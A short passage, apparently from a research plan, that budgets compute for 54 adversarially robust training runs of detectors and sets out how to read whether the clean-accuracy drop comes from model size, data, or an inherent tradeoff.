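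The experiment needs 54 HALO runs to cover three widths, two amounts of data and three robustness weights, with three repetitions of each combination. If each run took 23 hours, the total would be about 1,240 hours on one H100, and wider networks would take longer. The non-robust models would add little to this total, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes a training step take about nine times as much compute.

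If the drop in clean performance shrinks as networks get wider, the networks were probably too small or too simple for the task. If it shrinks only with more labelled images, the likely cause is too little data, as the theory of sample size suggests. If neither change reduces it, that would be better evidence of an unavoidable conflict between robustness and clean performance than any current result for detectors, although a better training loss might still reduce the drop.
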